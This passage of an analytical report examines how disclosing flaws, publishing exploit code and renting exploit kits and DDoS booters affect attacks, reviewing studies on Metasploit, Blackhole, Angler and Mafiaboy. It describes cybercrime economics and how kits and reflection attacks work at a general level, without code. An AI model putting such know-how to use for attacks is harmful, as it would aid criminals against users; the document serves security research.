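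The honeypots recorded attacks on only 44 of the 328 flaws. The team compared changes in attacks on published, unpatched flaws with changes in attacks on secret flaws to account for general trends. Publishing a flaw appeared to increase attacks by 0.74 per machine per day, and patching a flaw that was already public appeared to reduce them by 0.48.

Both figures depend on a sign error. Between two periods in January 2003, attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 a day to 0.28, but the calculation counts this as a rise of 1.96. With the sign corrected, publication adds only about a quarter of an attack per day, and the benefit of patching disappears. Even that increase reflects a drop in attacks on the secret flaws, from 2.38 a day in the first period to 0.11 in the second. Attacks on the published flaws were lower at the end of the year than at the start.

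The team also ran regressions on the full data, which do not rely on that calculation. One estimated that publication adds 0.11 attacks a day and that a patch adds a further 0.17, although the statistical support for the second figure is weak. A patch may attract attacks because it shows which part of the program the vendor changed, which can lead an attacker straight to the flaw. The first attack came after 16 days on average when a flaw came with a patch, compared with 40 days when it did not.

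Public exploit code had no significant effect in the study, but the test was very unlikely to detect one. Nearly every attacked flaw had its own term in the regression, which left little for the exploit-code variable to explain. The data were also limited because so few of the flaws were attacked.

In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, Bilge and Dumitras (2013) searched records from 11 million computers with Symantec security products for zero-day attacks, which exploit a flaw before its public disclosure. Symantec had kept a history of the programs its customers downloaded, including ones nobody recognised as harmful at the time. Bilge and Dumitras identified files that exploited known flaws, then checked whether anyone had downloaded them before the flaws became public.

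Symantec's data from 11 million machines showed 18 flaws from 2008 to 2011 that attackers had exploited before public disclosure. The attacks had gone on for 312 days on average, but 15 of the flaws were each used against fewer than 1,000 of the machines. After disclosure, the number of different malicious files exploiting these flaws grew by a factor of up to 100,000. Symantec recorded between 183 and 85,000 more variants each day, depending on the flaw.

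It looks as if a small group of capable attackers lost exclusive use of these exploits, but the figures count files, and one criminal can produce thousands of slightly different copies of a program. Bilge and Dumitras doubted that repackaging could explain so large a rise, and thought other malware writers were copying exploits that had already worked. Those writers need not have been novices. The sample is also biased towards flaws that became popular, because it includes a flaw only if Symantec had linked a named threat to it. An exploit that its users quietly dropped after disclosure would be easy to miss.

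### Full and limited disclosure compared

The growth after disclosure doesn't show which disclosure policy is better, because almost every flaw in these studies became public eventually. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compared flaws that finders published at once with flaws they first reported privately. It used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. These systems watch network traffic for signs of attack.

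Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of the firms, and it raised the risk of a first attack soon after the report. But the total number of attacks was about the same under both policies, because attacks on fully disclosed flaws also ended sooner. Mitra and Ransbotham think attackers moved on to other flaws because defenders put countermeasures in place earlier. *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (2013), their earlier analysis of alerts from 960 clients of a security company, found a slightly lower total under immediate disclosure.

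Full disclosure could cause more harm even if the number of attacks stays the same, because an attack in the first week is more likely to hit an unprotected machine than one six months later. The alerts aren't enough to tell whether it does. People who find flaws also choose how to disclose them, and may go public because a vendor has ignored them or because attacks have already begun. Flaws disclosed for these reasons might have attracted early attacks under either policy.

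People who find flaws can also sell them to some security companies, which use them to build protection for their customers. Bilge and Dumitras say that two programmes that buy flaws, at HP and Verisign, paid up to $10,000 for an exploit, and that 10% of flaws between 2000 and 2007 became public through them. *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?* (Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey, 2012) examined two years of alerts and found that attacks on flaws disclosed through these markets were fewer and spread less widely, although critics had feared that paying more people to find flaws would lead to more leaks.

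They also found a lower risk that attackers would exploit such a flaw at all. This finding is less certain, because an earlier version of the paper, Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey (2008), found no reduction in the likelihood of exploitation, only a delay and fewer alerts. Both versions suggest that limiting who knows about a flaw, while giving some defenders a head start, reduces the number of attacks.

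### Exploit code before the patch

Cyentia and Kenna reported the largest effects of publishing exploit code. Kenna commissioned the work, and its business depended on customers wanting to know which flaws attackers would use. The unusually large dataset covered 13 million machines and other assets at nearly 500 organisations, along with attacks detected by Fortinet, a firewall maker, and other sources.

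When exploit code came out before the patch, attacks on the flaw came an average of 98 days earlier (median 90). Kenna Security's *Responsible Exposure?* (2020), an earlier study of 473 exploited flaws, found a shift of 47 days. The analysts advised against making much of the difference between 47 and 98, because the gap between the two groups of flaws grows the longer they are observed.

Cyentia and Kenna found no sign that early exploit code alarms defenders into patching sooner. Organisations took 63 days on average to fix flaws whose exploit code came first, against 53 days when the patch came first. After three months they had fixed 46.3% of the first group and 49.1% of the second, according to SC Magazine's *Publishing exploits early doesn’t encourage patching or help defense, data shows*. The analysts also concluded that early exploit code does not hasten the release of patches, but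 they had measured how quickly customers install patches, not how quickly vendors write them. The 2005 study that Arora and colleagues cite is better evidence on vendors, though it concerns early disclosure in general.

Signatures took longer when the exploit came first, with a median of 27 days instead of four. Late signatures would tend to hide early attacks, which rules out the explanation that attacks only seemed to start earlier because public code helped security companies write signatures and detect attacks.

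The analysts treated what was left as strong support for the view that early code helps attackers. However, they measured the 98 days from the patch date, which depends on the vendor. Suppose exploit code appears on day 10 and attacks begin on day 40. If the vendor releases a patch on day 5, the code follows the patch and attacks begin 35 days after the patch. If the vendor takes until day 60, the code precedes the patch and attacks begin 20 days before the patch. Measured from the patch date, attacks begin 55 days earlier in the second case, even though the attackers behaved identically. Some of the 98 days could therefore come from slow vendors.

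Comparing flaws with and without public code avoids this problem. The following counts per 1,000 flaws published from 2017 to 2020 come from percentages that Cyentia Institute and Kenna Security reported.

| | Attackers exploited it | No exploitation seen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public exploit code | 13 | 52 | 65 |
| No known public code | 24 | 911 | 935 |
| Total | 37 | 963 | 1,000 |

Attackers were recorded exploiting 20% of the flaws with public exploit code, nearly eight times the 2.6% rate for other flaws. Yet about two-thirds of the flaws they exploited had no known public code. Some of those required none because an attacker could type commands into a web form.

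The study's best-known figure, that public code goes with nearly 15 times as much exploitation, applies only to the 37 flaws in the first column, of which 13 had public code and 24 did not. Attacks on the 13 also reached six times as many organisations. On these numbers, about nine-tenths of all recorded exploitation was against flaws with public code. Among flaws that let an attacker run programs on a remote machine, the exploitation ratio rose to nearly 30. We would expect this pattern if public code lets many more people attack, or lets the same people attack many more machines, but the data can't separate these explanations.

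### From 3.7% to 37.1%

Weaponised exploits have an even stronger association with attacks. Cyentia found that attackers exploited 3.7% of all flaws but 37.1% of those with an exploit in Metasploit. The second share is ten times the first. Researchers often compare such figures by their odds instead, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{0.371/0.629}{0.037/0.963} \approx \frac{0.590}{0.038} \approx 15$$

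The 3.7% exploitation rate covers all flaws, including those in Metasploit, so using it as the comparison slightly understates the contrast. The CVE list was growing by more than 1,200 flaws a month, and 10 to 20 new Metasploit exploits a month would cover about 1% of them. If so, attackers exploited 3.4% of the remaining flaws, and the odds ratio rises to about 17.

Programmers who write exploits for Metasploit prefer flaws in widely used software that give an attacker a lot of control. Criminals prefer those flaws too, so we can't conclude that adding an exploit to Metasploit multiplies the odds of attack by 17. Suppose that 600 of 10,000 flaws are attractive, and that attackers exploit 30% of those and 2% of the rest. Metasploit's developers write exploits for 100 flaws, 80 of them attractive, and this has no effect on what attackers do. Attackers would still exploit about 24% of the flaws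 with Metasploit exploits and 3.5% of the others, which makes the odds of attack about nine times as high for the first group.

| Type of flaw | Number | Share attackers exploit | Number in Metasploit | Of those, exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive | 600 | 30% | 80 | 24 |
| Ordinary | 9,400 | 2% | 20 | 0.4 |
| All | 10,000 | 3.7% | 100 | 24.4 |

In an imaginary world where Metasploit has no effect on which flaws attackers exploit, they exploit 24.4% of the flaws in Metasploit and about 3.5% of the others, an odds ratio of 9. If the true figure for flaws in Metasploit were 37.1%, the exploits would have raised the rate from about 24% to 37%. That is a real effect, but much smaller than the tenfold difference between 3.5% and 37.1% suggests.

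The order of events can also mislead. Developers may add an exploit because criminals are already using the flaw and companies want to test whether they are exposed. Public code also helps security companies write signatures, so they may notice attacks they would otherwise have missed. Jacobs said on the podcast that the figure is a correlation and does not show causation.

The figure is still useful to a company that has 10,000 unpatched flaws and needs to predict which ones attackers will use. A Metasploit exploit is a good clue, whatever the reason, and exploits for sale on black markets can serve the same purpose. Someone deciding whether to publish an exploit needs to know how many attacks it would add, which requires comparing flaws that were equally attractive to attackers beforehand. Publishing an exploit very likely adds some attacks, since people have tried new Metasploit exploits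 within a day of release, but nobody has measured the number well.

### Faster exploitation and shorter deadlines

Attackers have become much faster since these studies. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, estimated the mean time to exploit a flaw at 63 days in 2018, and the figure fell below zero in 2024, according to Suzu Labs' *Mean Time to Exploit Has Gone Negative. Security Strategy Has to Change* (2026). Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* puts it at minus seven days, meaning exploitation began on average a week before the patch.

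The mean can be negative even when most flaws are first exploited after the patch. If eight of ten flaws are exploited six days after their patches and the other two are exploited 60 days before, the mean is about minus seven days. A few long-running zero-day attacks can lower the average a lot, and skilled groups have generally carried out such attacks. Publication also can't have caused attacks that came before it. Mandiant's figure is a good reason not to rely on patches alone, but it is weak evidence about novices.

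Data from the security company Rapid7 are more relevant because they start from a flaw's publication. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) counts 146 newly disclosed serious flaws with confirmed exploitation in 2025, up from 71 in 2024 and seven in 2022. Their share of the flaws disclosed rose from under 0.1% to 0.8%. The US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to use. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) reports that the median time from a flaw's publication to its entry in the catalogue fell from 8.5 days to five, and the mean from 61 days to 28.5.

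CISA may have become quicker at adding flaws and Rapid7 better at spotting attacks, but that probably doesn't explain a twentyfold rise in three years. Rapid7 attributes the speed to AI and automation, but attackers were already getting faster before AI could write many exploits, so AI is probably only part of the reason.

Project Zero dropped its 90-plus-30 disclosure policy on 13 November 2026 because of AI. Silvanovich (2026) explains in *Policy and Disclosure* that language models help attackers find flaws and make it more likely that several people will find the same one. They also let attackers work out a flaw from its patch so quickly that zero time between patch and exploit is "a reasonable, though imperfect, model". Silvanovich therefore argues that the extra 30 days no longer protect anyone and may give users a false sense of secrecy. With AI, the team itself now finds several flaws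 a week in programs where it used to find a few a year, and negotiating with vendors over each one was becoming unmanageable.

Google's Project Zero will now publish a flaw's details 90 days after telling the vendor, whether or not a patch exists (Zorz, 2026, *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*). The period falls to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028 (Arghire, 2026, *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*). Three days after Project Zero's announcement, the AI company Anthropic, whose models also search for flaws, announced a similar change. In 2027, its deadline will drop from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest (Anthropic, 2026, *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*). Anthropic's reason, like Project Zero's, is that other people may find the same flaw (Zorz, 2026, *Anthropic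 vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*).

The old argument for coordinated disclosure depended on a privately reported flaw staying secret for a while. If attackers are likely to find the flaw themselves within weeks, a long deadline mostly protects slow vendors, although some vendors will miss a short one despite trying to meet it. Shepherd (2026) notes in *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure* that the new deadlines apply to open-source maintainers as well as companies. Many of those maintainers are volunteers.

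Customers will also have less time to install patches before the details are published. In 2021 Cyentia and Kenna praised Project Zero for adding the 30 days that it has now removed, and suggested that even longer would be better. In their data, organisations needed 97 days to fix half of their flaws even when the patch came before any exploit code. Silvanovich argues that withholding the details no longer gives these organisations extra time, because an attacker can get them from the patch. That is probably true of attackers who know how to direct an AI model through the work. A novice who can't do that may still depend on a published explanation or somebody else's code, and both could appear sooner under the new deadlines.

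## Exploit kits from MPack to Angler

A novice with a published exploit still needed somebody to weaponise it, put it on a server and replace it once enough people had installed the patch. From about 2006, when MPack appeared, developers sold this work as exploit kits, server software that tries exploits on the browsers of people who visit a web page. Blackhole, released in 2010, became the most popular kit and remained so until Russian police arrested its author in 2013. Angler later took its place, then disappeared in June 2016 along with most of the exploit kit trade.

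### How the business worked

The victim usually visited an ordinary website that criminals had broken into, and a series of hidden redirects took the browser to the kit's server. The kit checked the visitor's operating system, browser and plug-ins, which were add-ons such as Flash and Java that browsers of the time used to play video and run small programs. It then sent a matching exploit. If the exploit worked, the computer downloaded and ran the harmful program the attacker had chosen.

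*Manufacturing Compromise*, a 2012 paper by Grier, Ballard and colleagues, described how several businesses had grown up around this attack, letting customers choose how much of the work to buy. Developers sold or rented out the kits. Traffic sellers supplied visitors by the thousand from pop-up windows, redirects and other sources. Pay-per-install services sold access to machines they had already arranged to infect.

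| What the customer bought | What the supplier did | What the customer still had to do |
|---|---|---|
| A licence for the kit | Wrote and updated the exploits | Run a server, find visitors, supply the malware, make money from it |
| A rented server with the kit on it | Also ran the server | Find visitors, supply the malware, make money from it |
| Installations on infected machines | Also found the visitors | Supply the malware, make money from it |

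A single-domain licence for the Phoenix kit cost $400 in 2009 and at least $2,200 a few years later. Blackhole's author introduced server rental, charging up to $500 a month with support included. For another $50 a month, he disguised customers' malware so that antivirus programs would not recognise it, according to the journalist Brian Krebs's blog, Krebs on Security (2013).

A rented kit handled most of the preparation and all of the entry in the seven steps of an intrusion. The renter did not need to find a flaw, write an exploit or know which browser a victim used. The renter also did not need to spread through a network, since each home computer was a target in itself. Renters could buy malware too. Krebs on Security reports that most Blackhole customers used the kit to spread Zeus and Citadel, ready-made programs for stealing from online bank accounts. The renter still had to put these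 purchases together and get money out of a stolen bank login without being caught.

Some customers were bad at even the first of these. Nappa, Rafique and Caballero's *Driving in the Cloud* tracked 488 exploit servers over 11 months from March 2012. On one day, a single operation used 13 servers to distribute a file that did not run.

Members of affiliate programmes had to do the least. Nappa and colleagues found that the people behind Winwebsec, a fake antivirus program that charged victims for removing threats they didn't have, ran exploit servers for their affiliates. An affiliate only had to send visitors to a personal web address, and the programme supplied the exploits and the malware. An old version of Blackhole numbered its files in sequence, so the researchers could download them one after another, and they counted 108 affiliates.

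### What the kits delivered

Grier and colleagues started with 77,353 malicious web addresses on 16,302 domains. Google had found these in the spring of 2012 by visiting suspicious pages with a browser and recording which ones attacked it. The researchers collected more than 10,000 different malware files from these pages and from known Blackhole and Phoenix servers, then ran the files in a sealed laboratory and sorted them by behaviour.

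Blackhole was behind 28% of the domains where victims started, and Incognito, the next most popular kit, was behind 10%. Seven smaller kits accounted for roughly another 9%. Nearly all the other domains led straight to a malware file, so the team could not tell whether a kit had been involved. Among the domains that it could trace to a kit, Blackhole's share was therefore well over half. (The paper's summary credits nine kits with 92% of the malicious addresses, but that figure seems to include the direct links.)

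The kits and direct links delivered at least 32 families of malware. Grier and colleagues judged which mattered most using records of domain-name lookups, which show how often computers tried to reach each exploit site. The table groups the study's 17 leading families by how the criminals made money.

| Type of malware | Share of visits to exploit sites | Largest family |
|---|---|---|
| Droppers, which install other criminals' programs for a fee | 51% | ZeroAccess (35%) |
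| Programs that steal passwords and other data | 21% | SpyEye (8%) |
| Fake antivirus | 14% | Windows Custodian (10%) |
| Browser hijacking | 8% | Unnamed (5%) |
| Unwanted advertising | 2% | Clickpotato (2%) |
| Denial of service | 2% | Votwup (2%) |

Half of the visits led to droppers, so reselling infected machines was the biggest business the kits supplied. The shares are rough, because one American internet provider accounted for three-quarters of the lookups. They also measure visits, not infections.

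The only figure for infections is a much-quoted success rate of 9 to 14% of visitors, which Grier and colleagues took from screenshots of Blackhole's control panel and called anecdotal. Sellers advertised higher rates, usually 15 to 25% according to Allodi, Kotov and Massacci in *MalwareLab*. In their own experiments, the three did not rely on the kits' statistics in case developers had inflated them.

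Defenders were usually too slow. The domains that hosted exploits lasted a median of 2.5 hours. Google's Safe Browsing service, which warns people about dangerous pages, directly listed only 22% of these domains and took a median of 17 hours to do so. The domains it listed were longer-lived, with a median life of two days. For the rest, Google relied on having already spotted a page earlier in the chain of redirects.

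Nappa and colleagues tried to get 19 servers shut down by sending abuse reports to the internet companies responsible, and received seven replies. (The paper gives the share of unacknowledged reports as 61%, although 12 out of 19 is 63%.) The servers stayed up for an average of 4.3 days after a report. One provider disconnected a server at once. Another told the researchers to complain to its customer and wait five days, then sent them back to the customer when nothing had happened.

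These results probably make hosting companies look worse than they were overall, because the team reported only servers it had already watched for 24 hours, and 60% of exploit servers went offline within a day. Still, servers were cheap to replace. At least 60% were on commercial cloud hosting, and a basic virtual server cost $10 a month. Renting by the day could keep the loss from a shutdown below a dollar.

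### How many people used them

Russian police arrested Blackhole's author, who went by "Paunch", in October 2013. The security company Group-IB, which helped in the investigation, said he had more than 1,000 customers and earned $50,000 a month. The customers probably weren't all paying at once, because 1,000 people paying $500 a month would have brought in $500,000. If the $50,000 was all rent, he had about 100 paying customers in a typical month. The number would be higher if he earned $50,000 after expenses, and lower if some of it came from Cool, a more exclusive kit that he rented out for $10,000 a month.

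The server records also suggest hundreds of operators, not many thousands. Nappa and colleagues grouped servers that shared a domain, a malware file or some other part of their set-up, assuming that the same people ran them. One method gave 172 operations and a more cautious one gave 256. About two-thirds of the 172 used a single server, which lasted 14 hours on average. The others replaced servers as they lost them, using about six each, and lasted a median of five and a half days, though some lasted for months.

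An expert might also rent a server for an afternoon, so the single-server operations were not necessarily run by novices. Some customers were clearly experienced, including the gang behind Reveton, an early form of ransomware that locked computers with a fake police notice. That gang switched from Blackhole to Cool. Both samples are also incomplete. Blackhole was only one kit, and the 488 servers were those that volunteers and automated services had noticed.

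Even so, a few hundred operators is a small number compared with the traffic they reached. Grier and colleagues found that 1% of the domains leading to exploits received more than 22,500 lookups a day in their data, a quarter as many as Google's site. In the formula for yearly harm, the kits seem to have affected the number of attempts per attacker more than the number of attackers. A kit let one person attack everyone who opened a web page, so anyone who could get that much traffic could do a lot of damage, even without understanding the exploits.

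Nobody has a good figure for the damage. SecurityWeek reports that the authorities put it at 70 million roubles, or about $2 million, but Krebs on Security describes that sum as what Paunch and his associates earned, and notes that it excludes everything their customers stole.

### One renter's costs and income

The published prices give a rough estimate of what an infected machine cost. Suppose a renter paid $500 for a month of Blackhole and $50 to disguise the malware. Blackhole also charged $20 each time a customer changed domains, so ten changes would add $200. One traffic service paid its suppliers between $0.80 and $3 per thousand visits. The table uses the higher price and assumes the kit infected 10% of visitors. These figures don't include a price for installations, so the last column uses an invented income of 20 cents a machine.

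| Visits in the month | Fixed costs | Traffic | Machines infected | Cost per machine | Profit at 20 cents each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $750 | $30 | 1,000 | 78 cents | −$580 |
| 100,000 | $750 | $300 | 10,000 | 10.5 cents | $950 |
| 1,000,000 | $750 | $3,000 | 100,000 | 3.75 cents | $16,250 |

On these assumptions, a beginner with a little traffic lost money using the same software that earned a well-connected criminal a lot. A renter would probably have paid more for traffic than the service paid its suppliers, which would raise the costs in the bottom row most. The income is the weakest assumption. It might have been a few cents per machine for someone who resold the machines in bulk, or much more for someone who could empty bank accounts. The amount depended on skills the kit did not provide.

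### How kits aged

Allodi and two colleagues at the University of Trento collected 34 kits that had leaked from criminal markets and tested ten of them, released between 2007 and 2011. They wanted to know how long a kit would keep working as people updated their software.

In their first experiment, they set up about 40 vulnerable combinations of software for each version of Windows XP and varied the contents of the browser's memory. They expected each exploit to work some of the time, but every exploit worked either always or never. The developers had made the exploits reliable enough that what was in memory hardly mattered. If that was also true outside the laboratory, a success rate of about 10% mostly reflected how many visitors had software old enough to attack.

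For the second experiment, the team gathered 247 versions of Firefox, Internet Explorer, Flash, Adobe Reader and Java from 2005 to 2013. They divided the years into seven overlapping two-year periods, so that a computer from 2007 would not have a program from 2012, and generated 30 random combinations of software for each period. They had each virtual computer visit each kit for 60 seconds. Instead of malware, the kits delivered a harmless program that reported back when it ran.

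The kits worked about equally well on software from 2005 to 2009, and much worse on anything newer. Eleonore infected about half of the machines with software from 2006 to 2008, but few with software from two years later. Crimepack and Shaman's Dream never did as well, but still infected some machines with software from 2010 to 2012. Bleeding Life, released in 2010, did best against software from 2009 to 2011 and failed completely against anything later.

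Six of the ten kits performed identically in every period, which suggests that they contained the same exploits. The six included Seo, from 2010, and the 2007 version of MPack, so a customer who bought Seo when it was new may have paid for three-year-old exploits. An expert could have examined the code or asked around, but a novice had little besides the advertisement to judge a kit by.

The experiment gave every combination of software equal weight, although a kit on sale in 2010 would have been used against many more computers from 2009 than from 2006. It also left out Chrome, and about a fifth of the Flash installations failed, so its exact infection rates do not indicate the real rates on the internet. The comparison between old and new software is more reliable. A kit lost its value within a few years unless someone kept adding exploits, so a leaked copy was worth much less to a novice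 than a subscription.

### Which flaws the kits used

Kit developers needed surprisingly few flaws. For *Quantitative assessment of risk reduction with cybercrime black market monitoring*, Allodi, Shim and Massacci spent more than a year and a half recording what sellers advertised. The 90 or so kits on their list attacked only 126 different flaws in total. They compared this list with 90 million attacks that Symantec's products had recorded from 2009 to 2012.

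The flaws in the kits made up about 20% of the flaws that attackers were using against home computers, but were used in up to 40% of the attacks. In September 2011, they accounted for close to 100% of the attacks on browsers and plug-ins. More than 40% of all the attacks used flaws that scored below 9 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale. An organisation that patched only the highest-rated flaws would have left those open.

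To compare the two ways of choosing what to patch, the team borrowed a formula from research on seat belts:

$$E = 100\left(1 - \frac{p_{\text{low}}}{p_{\text{high}}}\right)$$

Here $p_{\text{high}}$ is the share of flaws flagged as dangerous that attackers exploited, and $p_{\text{low}}$ is the share of other flaws that they exploited. If attackers exploited 50% of the flaws in kits and 5% of the rest, $E$ would be 90%. The team interpreted $E$ as the reduction in exploitation that would follow from patching the flaws in kits. Patching these flaws gave up to 20% more expected reduction in attacks than choosing flaws by severity score.

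The analogy with seat belts is imperfect because attackers could switch to a different flaw if everybody patched the first, whereas one driver's seat belt does not make another driver crash. As with exploits in Metasploit, kit developers may also have picked flaws that criminals were already attacking. A flaw's inclusion in a kit was a good warning sign for defenders, but how many attacks patching it would have prevented depends on how quickly attackers would have replaced the exploit.

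### The work-averse attacker

Attackers were slow to replace exploits, according to Allodi, Massacci and Williams in *The Work-Averse Cyber Attacker Model*. They assume that developing an exploit takes time and money, and that an attacker who targets the general public will keep using old exploits until a new one is worth developing. Many security guidelines rest on the assumption that criminals will use any serious flaw they can find.

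Suppose an attacker's exploits work on a fraction $\theta$ of $N$ computers. As people install patches and antivirus updates, the number still open to attack after time $t$ falls to

$$N\theta e^{-\lambda t}$$

where $\lambda$ is the speed at which defences spread. A new exploit is worth only the extra computers it adds. If the old exploits still work on most machines, it adds few, because a computer that is open to both exploits yields no more money than a computer open to one.

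As an example with invented numbers, suppose a group infects 100,000 machines a month and earns 10 cents from each, and patching reduces its infections by 3% a month. A new exploit would cost $20,000 and bring infections back to 100,000 a month, after which they would decline at the same rate. If the group bought the exploit after one month, it would gain 3,000 infections in the first month and slightly fewer each month after that. Those extra infections would never earn more than $10,000 in total, so the exploit would not pay for itself. If the group waited a year before buying, the exploit would add about 30,600 infections in its first month and pay for itself within eight months.

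The model predicts that mass attackers will use one exploit per version of a program, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and be slow to adopt new exploits. To test this, Allodi and colleagues used Symantec's records from more than a million computers, each followed for up to three years. For computers attacked at least twice, they checked whether the second attack was on the same flaw as the first.

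The second attack was more likely to target the same flaw as the first until more than two years had passed. Among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% still used the same exploits. Attackers seldom used two flaws in the same version of a program. Internet Explorer 7 was an exception, but the exploit code for the second flaw was almost a copy of the code for the first, so it would have taken very little work to write.

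The evidence is consistent with the model but doesn't prove the attackers' motive. Symantec recorded only the attacks its products detected, and they detected old exploits more easily than new ones. The records also don't identify the attackers, so two attacks on the same flaw three years apart could come from one lazy group or from two novices who had bought copies of the same old kit. The team's statistical models explained only about a tenth of the variation in how many machines were attacked.

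A developer who rents out a kit can spread the cost of an exploit over every customer. Paunch worked with a buyer, known as "J.P. Morgan", who in early 2013 announced a budget of $100,000 for new exploits and later doubled it. Few renters could have justified spending that much on their own. The kits gave novices access to exploits that they could neither write nor afford, but the developer still had a reason not to add one before it was needed.

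### Arrests, better software and the end of the trade

The arrest of Blackhole's author ended his kit, but the market continued. J.P. Morgan responded by raising the budget to $450,000 and announcing plans for a new kit. Angler, which had first appeared earlier in 2013, grew more popular after the arrest. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes it as one of several kits that filled the gap. There were 70 kits in 2014, according to Trend Micro's *Exploits as a Service*. A Moscow court sentenced Paunch, whose real name was Dmitry Fedotov, to seven years in a penal colony in April 2016 (Krebs on Security, 2016). By then, Angler accounted for about two-thirds of kit traffic.

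Angler belonged to the Lurk gang, which allegedly stole more than $45 million from Russian companies and banks. Kaspersky Lab's *Angler by Lurk* (2016) says the gang developed the kit and rented it to others. Russian authorities announced the arrest of 50 suspects at the end of May 2016, and Angler disappeared after 7 June. Softpedia's *Email address found used for registering C&C domain names* (2016) reports that Cisco researchers found further links between the gang and Angler's servers.

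This time, Security Affairs' *Exploit kit traffic drops by 96% since April, what is happening?* described a collapse of the whole market rather than a move to the next supplier. If Angler had two-thirds of the traffic in April, its loss would explain a fall of only 67%, so the other kits' combined traffic must have dropped by almost 90% as well. Part of that drop came from Nuclear, another major kit, which went quiet at about the same time. Malwarebytes' *A look at the Angler-less exploit kit scene* (2016) found that Neutrino had mostly replaced Angler, but the traffic figures suggest it was leading a much smaller market.

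Some customers had left Angler before the police announced the arrests that seem to explain its sudden end. Proofpoint's *Is Angler EK Sleeping with the Fishes?* reports that as early as 11 May, Neutrino was delivering CryptXXX, ransomware that researchers had previously seen only with Angler. By mid-May, Angler's traffic was falling sharply. Its operators may have been winding it down, or customers may have heard that something was wrong or just been trying another kit, as they often did.

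Better software is a more convincing reason why no later kit became as big as Blackhole or Angler. Chrome had updated itself silently since its release in 2008, and other browsers came to do the same, so fewer visitors had old versions. Plug-ins were also disappearing. Krebs on Security noted Oracle's announcement in early 2016 that the next major version of Java would no longer plug into browsers. Browser makers gradually restricted Flash, and Adobe stopped supporting it at the end of 2020.

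At $3 per thousand visits, a renter would have paid 3 cents in traffic for each infected machine if the kit infected 10% of visitors, and 30 cents if it infected 1%. Exploits for up-to-date browsers are also harder to write and much more expensive to buy, so a developer would have had to charge more for a kit even though it infected fewer visitors.

But software updates spread too slowly to explain a 96% drop in about two months, and a great many computers still had Java and Flash in June 2016. Arrests probably explain the timing of Angler's end, while changes in software are probably why nothing replaced it on the same scale. The main evidence is that competitors took over after police removed the leading kit in 2013, but the trade shrank after police did the same in 2016. These are only two cases, and the 2016 arrests may also have reached deeper into the business. The best test would be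 to measure how the share of vulnerable visitors changed over these years, but nobody seems to have done so.

Kits had already become too expensive for many novices. Blackhole cost $500 a month, Angler cost a few thousand, and Neutrino's sellers raised their price from $3,500 to $7,000 as Angler faded. Developers rented some kits by the day or hour, so a newcomer could try one, but few could have afforded to run a kit all month while learning how to make money from it.

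Neutrino, RIG, Magnitude and the lesser-known Sundown stayed in use for a time. Criminals moved much of their malware distribution to email, which they had been using alongside the kits for years. In 2016, a network of hijacked computers called Necurs sent hundreds of millions of messages carrying the Dridex banking malware and Locky ransomware. Ransomware gangs later relied heavily on stolen passwords too. Neither method needs a flaw in the browser, so up-to-date software does little to protect someone who can be persuaded to open an attachment or type a password into a fake page.

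## DDoS attacks for hire and the release of Mirai's source code

A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack uses many computers at once to knock a target offline, without having to break into it. Someone who rented an exploit kit still had to make money from the machines it infected, but a teenager can buy a DDoS attack just to knock an opponent out of an online game. Novices have bought these attacks in much larger numbers than they rented exploit kits, although the largest published figures count accounts, many of which are probably idle.

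### Mafiaboy and the billion-dollar estimates

In February 2000, a 15-year-old from near Montreal who called himself Mafiaboy attacked the websites of 11 companies, including Amazon, eBay, Yahoo and CNN. Canadian police told IT World Canada that he had broken into 75 computers, mostly on university networks, and planted a flooding program that another hacker had given him and asked him not to use maliciously. The lead investigator said the police "never saw him trying to write anything". His lawyer replied that he had modified the program to make it far more powerful, but this was hard to check because Mafiaboy had got rid of his hard drive.

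The lawyer also asked why, if such attacks were easy, nobody had crippled other commercial networks in the year since. A security consultant said that anyone could find flooding programs with a search engine. If both were right, a shortage of tools does not explain the lack of further attacks. Big websites may have improved their defences, and probably few of the people who could have copied Mafiaboy wanted to.

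The Yankee Group, a research consultancy, put the damage at $1.2 billion, and investigators later suggested $1.7 billion. Genosko writes in *Learning From Mafiaboy* that estimates like these relied on largely guessed figures for lost sales, falls in share prices, security upgrades and the cost of winning back customers' confidence. The judge complained that none of the companies had come forward to state its losses.

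As a measure of lost business, both totals look far too high. If each of the 11 companies sold $3 billion of goods a year online, a generous figure for most of them, a full day without sales would have cost them $90 million together. To lose $1.2 billion, all 11 would have had to be offline for 13 days, with no customers returning later to order. CNN said its site slowed down at 7 p.m., never went offline, and was protected again by 8:30. IT World Canada had earlier reported, in its story on the arrest, more than four hours of disruption, which is still far less than 13 days.

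Police traced Mafiaboy partly because he bragged about the attacks in chat rooms. His lawyer argued in court that the attacks were security tests that might have led to a job. The judge called this a pretext and concluded that Mafiaboy mainly wanted credit from other hackers. Many of them were calling him a "script kiddie" and a "packet monkey". He was sentenced to eight months of open custody, a year of probation and a $250 fine, payable to charity.

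### What a booter sells and who buys it

Mafiaboy had to take control of 75 computers before he could attack anyone, whereas a booter's customer leaves that work to the operator. Many booters use reflection, in which they send small requests to badly configured servers and forge the return address so that much larger replies go to the victim.

A month's subscription to a booter typically cost $10 to $20, according to *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019). *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that attacks usually last five to ten minutes. They can cut off a home connection or an unprotected website but are often too weak to shut down a major site. Operators say they sell stress tests of a customer's own servers, which is why booters are also called "stressers", but customers use them to throw opponents out of online games and to disrupt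 school exams.

Leaks and police seizures have exposed the attack logs of several booters. Collier and colleagues used three of these logs to check their own data.

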